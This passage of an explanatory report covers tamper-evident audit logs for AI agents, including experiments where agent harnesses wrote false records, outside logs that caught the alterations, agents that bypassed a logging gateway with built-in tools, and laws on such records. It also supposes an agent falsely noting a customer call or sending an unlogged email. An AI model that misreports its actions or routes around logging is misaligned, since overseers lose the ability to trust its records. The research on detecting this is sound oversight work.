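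The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final event. Adding the Merkle trees exposed them all. Neither method exposed a "fork", a second, internally consistent version of the log, but comparing the log with the published hashes exposed the fork in all ten cases. A company that rewrote its own log would produce something like a fork, so the published hashes matter most in a dispute between companies. These results follow from the design and show that the software works as intended, but they don't show how often it would catch a real culprit.

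### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an event, about 27 more than the 20.3 for plain logging. Their abstract gives the total, about 48, as the time the system "adds". *AuditWeave* (2026), another chained recorder, took 22.4 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for adding the same events to a list in memory.

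Nian and colleagues report a much longer median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls to Aegis, a checkpoint for agents' tool calls that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe in *AEGIS*. The slowest 1% took more than 23 milliseconds. But Aegis also scans each call for signs of risk and checks it against policy before writing a signed, chained record, which puts it at level 3. The tests ran on different systems, but the gap suggests that hashing and signing account for very little of the 8.3 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues include Aegis's developers, but a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would be unlikely to notice even a delay several times as long.

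Publishing the hashes takes money as well as time. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events unpublished. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but cost ten times as much. Many companies don't need a blockchain. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and a timestamping service that both sides already trust may be cheaper and simpler.

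### A valid chain of false entries

All these methods protect an entry after a program has written it. If the agent's software records that it called the customer when it didn't, the chain will preserve the false statement. If the software never records the blocked draft, the next entry will link to the one before it, with no gap. The Copilot entries that lacked file names would have passed the same checks.

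Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record kept by its harness, the software that runs the agent, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

The researchers also found an unplanned case in SWE-agent, another coding agent. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason.

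Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records. The AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

### Comparing two accounts

A second record that the harness couldn't write to worked much better. In this outside log, Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file it changed. Software then compared the two records. The harness had omitted anything found only in the outside log, and had added or changed anything found only in its own record.

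On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions and changes raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

Logging the conversation with the model isn't enough by itself. In a further experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own record, so the record matched the conversation. But the outside log also held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which the software test failed.

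The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of seven minutes or less, so longer tasks could reveal other problems. The organisation running the agent would normally run the second log too, and could alter both. To check for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched.

A company can build the same separation with a gateway that the agent has no credentials to alter. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one that runs on a separate machine. In tests with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway.

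Sequence numbers can show that a record has gone missing between the gateway and the log. If the gateway numbers every request and the log goes from 41 to 43, the record of request 42 is missing. But a request that bypasses the gateway never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

The receiving system's log can reveal a request that is missing from the agent's log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues leave the sender undecided until another record, such as the identifier of the sending program, shows who sent it.

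They also show that such records can disprove a claim more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose Alice's company says that a supervisor approves every email its agents send. One email with no recorded approval disproves this if the approval log is complete. To confirm the claim, the company needs evidence that no email is missing from the records. If the company's agents and their operators write all the records, that evidence can't exist, because the records would look the same if an agent had sent one more email that nobody approved or logged.

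### Who should hold the record

The vendor that supplies an agent often has the most detailed account of the agent's prompts, replies and tool calls. It also has reason to leave out failures that make its product look bad, or material that could cause trouble for its customers, as Axon did when it chose not to store police drafts. But vendors can also have a commercial reason to adopt logs they can't edit. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that they do so "because it closes deals". Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a paid witness service, and says most early users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

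The organisation that uses the agent knows things the vendor may not, such as who approved an email and what the customer received. But the organisation's record may become evidence against it. Alice's company, for example, might readily keep proof that the agent promised a refund, but take less care to keep a copy of the screen that its supervisor approved in ten seconds.

An independent custodian has less at stake in any one incident, but it still depends on others for the records it receives and probably on one of them for its fees. Keeping full copies would create another place from which customers' data could leak, while a custodian that keeps only hashes can't replace a record the company loses. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a published hash would then prove that the log had existed, but nobody could recover its contents.

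Splitting the record is safer than choosing one of these custodians. Alice's company could keep the full entries, its email provider could keep a separate delivery log, and an outside witness could store the entry count and latest hash every hour. The company couldn't then change last week's approval without contradicting the witness's record, or hide a sent email without contradicting the provider's log. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, three teams at the same firm handle the agent, the approvals and the mail gateway. That protects against a dishonest employee, but less well if senior managers want all three logs changed.

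### Reasons to keep less

Saving the blocked draft in Alice's case copies another customer's details into the log, where more people may be able to read them. Prompts can contain medical histories, salaries or anything else an employee pastes into them. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between this rule and keeping such records, but do not resolve it.

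A detailed log of an agent's work also records its user's working day. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) says managers can examine one person's use of Copilot on a particular day, and suggests using this to find out who needs training. A manager could use the same data to rank staff. If employees expect that, some may turn to personal AI accounts, and the company will have no record of that work.

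Companies also worry that an opponent in a lawsuit may demand any records they save. This is a fair reason not to keep years of irrelevant chat, but a poor one for discarding the only evidence of how a disputed decision was made.

Storage is a weaker objection, at least for structured entries. Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for plain logging, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte. Full prompts and files take more. Dai and colleagues' outside log was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, though much of that was duplicate copies of files.

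Reading everything is harder than storing it. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 actions, and Zorz calculates that someone reading one a minute would need twelve days without a break. Well-chosen fields reduce the reading. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a text search for a policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one.

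### What is lost by keeping less

A company can log only metadata, such as the actor, time, action and object, as Mishra and Sharad's scheme does. This keeps most personal details out of the log. In Alice's case, the log would show that the supervisor approved draft 2, but not that draft 2 contained a promise of a refund.

If the company stores a hash of the email's text and the customer later produces a copy, the company can hash that copy to check whether it matches the version it sent. The hash is not useful if nobody has a copy. A plain hash also doesn't always hide the content. Someone could find a hashed refund amount by hashing every likely amount until one matched. Halo-record stores hashes with a redacted summary, but it redacts by looking for common patterns, so unusual personal details could remain in the summary.

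Another approach is to keep everything and limit who can read it. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. This works while the company cooperates. But the event keys all come from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

Deleting content after a fixed period limits all these risks, and it doesn't have to break a hash chain. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry and its hashes. This may not count as deletion under privacy law, because the remaining fields may still identify someone.

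The main problem with fixed retention is that people sometimes discover incidents after the logs have been deleted. GitHub lets companies view agents' activity for the past 180 days, and Microsoft keeps its Copilot audit logs for the same period by default. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, more than 180 days later, when a 180-day limit would already have deleted the entries.

GitHub's audit log also leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot on their own computers. Since July 2026, the stream that GitHub is testing with some large customers has included these prompts, along with responses and tool calls. It sends them to a system the customer chooses. Customers can also request this data directly, but only for the last 48 hours. If a company hasn't set up the stream and learns on Thursday of a mistake made on Monday, the prompts could already be unavailable.

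With the stream, the company decides how long to keep its developers' prompts and who may read them, and it can keep some parts of the record longer than others. Unless the law requires it to keep them longer, Alice's company could delete the text of its emails after a year and keep the entries and hashes for longer. It could then still show that the supervisor approved the version that went out, but it would need the customer's copy to show what that version promised.

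## What do laws and courts require of these records?

Alice's company must follow the law in deciding what to log and how long to keep it, and a court may later have to decide how far to trust those logs. Long before companies used AI agents, British courts trusted one set of computer records too much, and hundreds of people were wrongly convicted.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office. From 1999 it tracked sales and cash in local branches run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on evidence from Horizon.

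A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, arguing that faults in Horizon had produced the shortfalls. The Post Office replied that the system was robust and counterclaimed, including for fraud, according to the 2019 judgment on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's site (2026). The judge ruled for the subpostmasters on the main technical questions. According to a Post Office board paper, the judge found that the version in use from 2000 to 2010 was "not robust" and that there was a "material risk" that bugs in that version and its successor had caused shortfalls in branches.

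The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff had wide powers to edit branch data remotely, under "inadequate" controls. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this and accepted it only shortly before the trial.

In the older version, when Fujitsu's staff inserted a transaction remotely at a central server, it normally had a counter number showing where it came from, so an expert could pick it out. But staff could also insert a transaction remotely through the branch's own counter, and it could then look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, described this method to the court. A Fujitsu witness at first disputed his account but later accepted it.

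Like Alice's log line, such an entry records one person's action under another person's name. Alice had asked an agent to do the work, but a subpostmaster might not know that anyone else had changed the accounts. Bugs probably explain more of the false shortfalls than remote changes do. Still, once outsiders could write to a branch's accounts under the subpostmaster's name, the name alone could not prove who had made an entry.

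### Presuming that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This common-law rule took its present form more than two decades ago, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to show that a computer was reliable before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement at the end of the 1990s.

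Subpostmasters could defeat the presumption by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults, so subpostmasters could often offer little more than a denial. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, concluded that the Post Office had maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

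It is unclear how much of this was the presumption's fault. If the Post Office had handed over its records of known bugs, defence lawyers could have rebutted the presumption in many cases. But the presumption gave the Post Office less reason to look for those records, since it could win without them.

The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It proposed to keep the presumption for some kinds of digital evidence and to consider removing it for others. BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the presumption was "increasingly unfit", Computer Weekly reported. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had sought reform for years, wanted a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would update regularly. The judge in the Horizon trial has warned that there is no simple replacement. If prosecutors had to prove that every till and phone was working, as under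 the old statute, they would spend much of their time on machines that nobody doubted.

In September 2026, the government's website still labelled the exercise a "closed call for evidence", the label it usually uses before the government publishes a response. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force.

Removing it would have helped subpostmasters whose losses came from bugs. It would do less for someone in Alice's position, because every computer involved in sending her email worked properly. Her lawyer would need to find out who or what else could act under her name, and a certificate that the mail server was working properly wouldn't show that.

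### What the EU requires high-risk systems to log

The European Union's AI Act deals with logs more directly, but its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI built into certain regulated products and AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. An agent that answers complaints about late deliveries would not normally count as high-risk. Suppose Alice's company also uses an agent to screen job applications.

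Under the main duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The Act calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but for most systems it doesn't list the fields that logs must contain.

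Some compliance guides apply a rule for one kind of high-risk system to all of them. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide, says that the logs of high-risk systems must identify the people involved in human oversight. *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* also lists the people who review the results as part of the mandatory contents.

That rule is in Article 12(3), and it covers the systems in point 1(a) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which are for remote biometric identification. Such a system might compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. It might also search a broadcaster's archive for public figures, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. For each use, the log must be able to record:

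- when the use started and ended
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The last item refers to a separate safeguard, under which at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So even here the Act requires a record of who checked the match, but not of who requested the search or which agent ran it on whose behalf.

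Whether the hiring agent's log must show the delegation chain depends on how a regulator reads "appropriate". Suppose a sub-agent misreads foreign degrees and the main agent rejects the applicants as a result. If the log recorded only the final rejections, the fault would be very hard to find, and a regulator could reasonably say that the log fails its purpose of helping to spot risks. The company could answer that the Act requires traceability of the system's functioning and mentions neither sub-agents nor principals. The technical standards that might have settled the question are late.

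### How long, and from when

Under *Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company that supplies a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change either period. Financial firms keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

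Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Hiring logs may need to be kept longer, since a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until a year later. The duty is also limited to logs "under their control", so if the agent searches applicants' names through an outside service and only that service logs the searches, the supplier and the employer may have no duty to keep those logs.

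Article 26 also requires the employer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require each log entry to identify the person assigned.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 above its text of Article 19. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July, postponed them. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 alone and gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the change. The new dates are:

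| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| AI used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A hiring agent that goes into service in November 2027 might therefore be exempt from the logging duties for years. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because suppliers often replace the underlying model or rewrite the instructions. A new model could change which applicants the agent rejects, but a regulator might not consider it a significant change in design.

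The 2026 regulation also lets the European Commission limit the logging duties for some products if other EU laws already give equal protection. But it lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to keep any data the office needs to check their compliance. Such an order could preserve a log beyond six months if the company receives it before deleting the log.

### How a log becomes evidence in the United States

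American evidence rules instead govern what happens when someone brings a log to court, and don't require a company to keep one. Suppose the customer sues over the refund in federal court, and the company offers its original line, `alice, email.send, 10:42, success`, as evidence. The line would usually go through these steps.

1. The company shows that the line is what the company says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can do this by describing the logging system and showing that the system produces an accurate result.
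2. Instead of calling a witness, the company can use a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) allows this for records that an electronic process generated, and Rule 902(14) for data copied from a device.
3. The company deals with any hearsay objection. It can rely on the exception for routine business records, which requires a regular practice of making such records at or near the time. It can also argue that the line isn't hearsay, because the rules define hearsay as a person's statement and no person wrote this one.
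4. The customer can object that the source or method of the record is untrustworthy, or accept the line and argue about what it proves.

Alice's line would probably pass all four steps. An expert could truthfully certify that the logging system accurately records the account behind each email. To certify copied data, an expert usually compares hashes. Neither certificate would show whether Alice or an agent wrote the email, so a judge or jury who didn't know that the company used agents might wrongly conclude that Alice wrote it.

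Critics have argued that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, a memo for the committee that drafts the evidence rules addressed this criticism in October 2025. The memo warned that repealing the rule could cause trouble for simple machine records.

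It is harder to tell how the hearsay rules apply to what an AI agent writes itself. A company might offer as evidence an agent's false note that it telephoned a customer. If a clerk had written the note, the business-records exception would require the information to come from someone with knowledge of the call. Because the agent isn't a person, a court might decide that the hearsay rules don't apply to its note, which could then be easier to admit than the clerk's.

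A forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, identifies a similar gap, according to the abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin thinks the rules of evidence mostly cope with AI, since experts must already show that their tools are reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a witness who isn't an expert from repeating an AI's conclusion, such as a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for the solution. That would suit the false note, because the objection to hearsay is that the other side can't question whoever made the claim, and the other side can't usefully cross-examine the agent either.

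### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers proposed Rule 707, which would hold some machine output to the standards for expert testimony. The rule would apply when a party offers the output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the standards: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a proper application of those methods to the case. Output from simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt.

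The rule probably wouldn't have applied to Alice's line, since a witness doesn't need expertise to say that a message went out at 10:42. It could well have applied to an automated reconstruction of her morning. If a program inferred from timing that the complaint agent had opened the other customer's order, the company would have had to show that the inference was reliable. The rule would have been most useful when someone worked out the delegation chain afterwards, and would have added little when the chain was recorded at the time.

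The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. The Department of Justice, which voted against it, thought the existing rule on experts already covered AI evidence. The law firm Baker Botts counted more than 70 written comments in response. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would catch location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others worried that only rich parties could afford the experts. Some thought the rule was too narrow because it would apply only if the party offering the evidence admitted that a machine had produced it.

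The last objection matters for records like Alice's. A company that logs an agent's work under an employee's name may not know or disclose that AI was involved. Nothing would then prompt the court to apply the rule.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to go ahead for now with its proposed rule on AI evidence. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) says it has revised the text and plans further study, along with work on deepfakes. Proskauer attributes the decision to the Standing Committee, which reviews the Advisory Committee's proposals, but the Advisory Committee had already held the rule back. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Courts must therefore apply their existing rules to AI evidence.

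### An agent with a clinician's login

Some laws for particular industries require organizations to track which individual used a system. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the health-privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. These organizations must "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". They must also have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and must verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be.

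Suppose a doctor's AI agent uses the doctor's login overnight to open forty patients' files for the next day's clinic. The log records all forty entries under the doctor's number. Does the hospital comply with the laws on access records?

The argument for yes is that the number belongs to one doctor, who authorised the work. The rule defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access, and a program isn't obviously either. On this reading the agent is a tool and, like the doctor's web browser, doesn't need its own number.

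The case against is that the number is meant to track who looked at a patient's file, and an agent chooses which files to open, unlike a browser, which opens the file the doctor clicks on. If a patient complains that someone read their record without good reason, the hospital can't tell from the log whether the doctor was prying or the agent opened the wrong file. The duty to verify identity is also harder to satisfy, because the system checks the doctor's credentials but then deals with the agent.

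The wording allows both readings. The argument against compliance seems stronger when an agent works unattended than when it fetches a single file while the doctor watches. A hospital can avoid the dispute by giving the agent its own number and linking that number to the doctor.

### Who answers, and what the log must show

These rules have different aims, so they require different things. Of the rules in the table, California's law on AI-drafted police reports comes closest to requiring a history of how a document was made.

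| Rule | Does it require a log? | Whom must the record identify? | Does it require the delegation chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Yes | No one in particular | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes | The people who verify results | No |
| HIPAA security rule | Yes | Each user | No |
| California's police-report law | Yes | The officer and whoever used the AI | In part, through the first draft and source recordings |
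| US federal evidence rules | No | No one in particular | No |

Lawmakers have some reason to stop there. A customer who wants the promised refund doesn't need to know which sub-agent promised it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him, but the tribunal disagreed. Because the passenger had kept a screenshot and the airline was responsible for its own website, the tribunal didn't have to find out how the chatbot had arrived at its answer.

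A rule written around delegation chains could also go out of date. Engineers haven't yet agreed on a format for linking one company's records to another's, so a legislature that specified the fields now might force companies to record the wrong ones. A general duty of traceability lets regulators ask for more as the technology stabilizes.

This approach works less well when the question is what one person did. A court can hold Alice's company to a promise without deciding who made it, but before an employer dismisses Alice or a prosecutor charges her with fraud, someone has to establish that she made the promise or at least knew about it. The subpostmasters were in that position, with their user names in the accounts, and the records that might have cleared them belonged to the organisations on the other side. Of the rules in the table, only the evidence rules apply to Alice's company, and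 they would let it produce her line in court without requiring it to have kept anything else.

The chain also matters when companies argue over who should bear a loss. If Alice's company pays for the mistaken refund and blames the agent's supplier, it will have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the company's instructions or the supervisor's approval. Its contract with the supplier could require the necessary logging, including a delegation number on every tool call, and give the company a right to copies. Alice and the customer aren't parties to that contract, so they generally couldn't enforce those terms.
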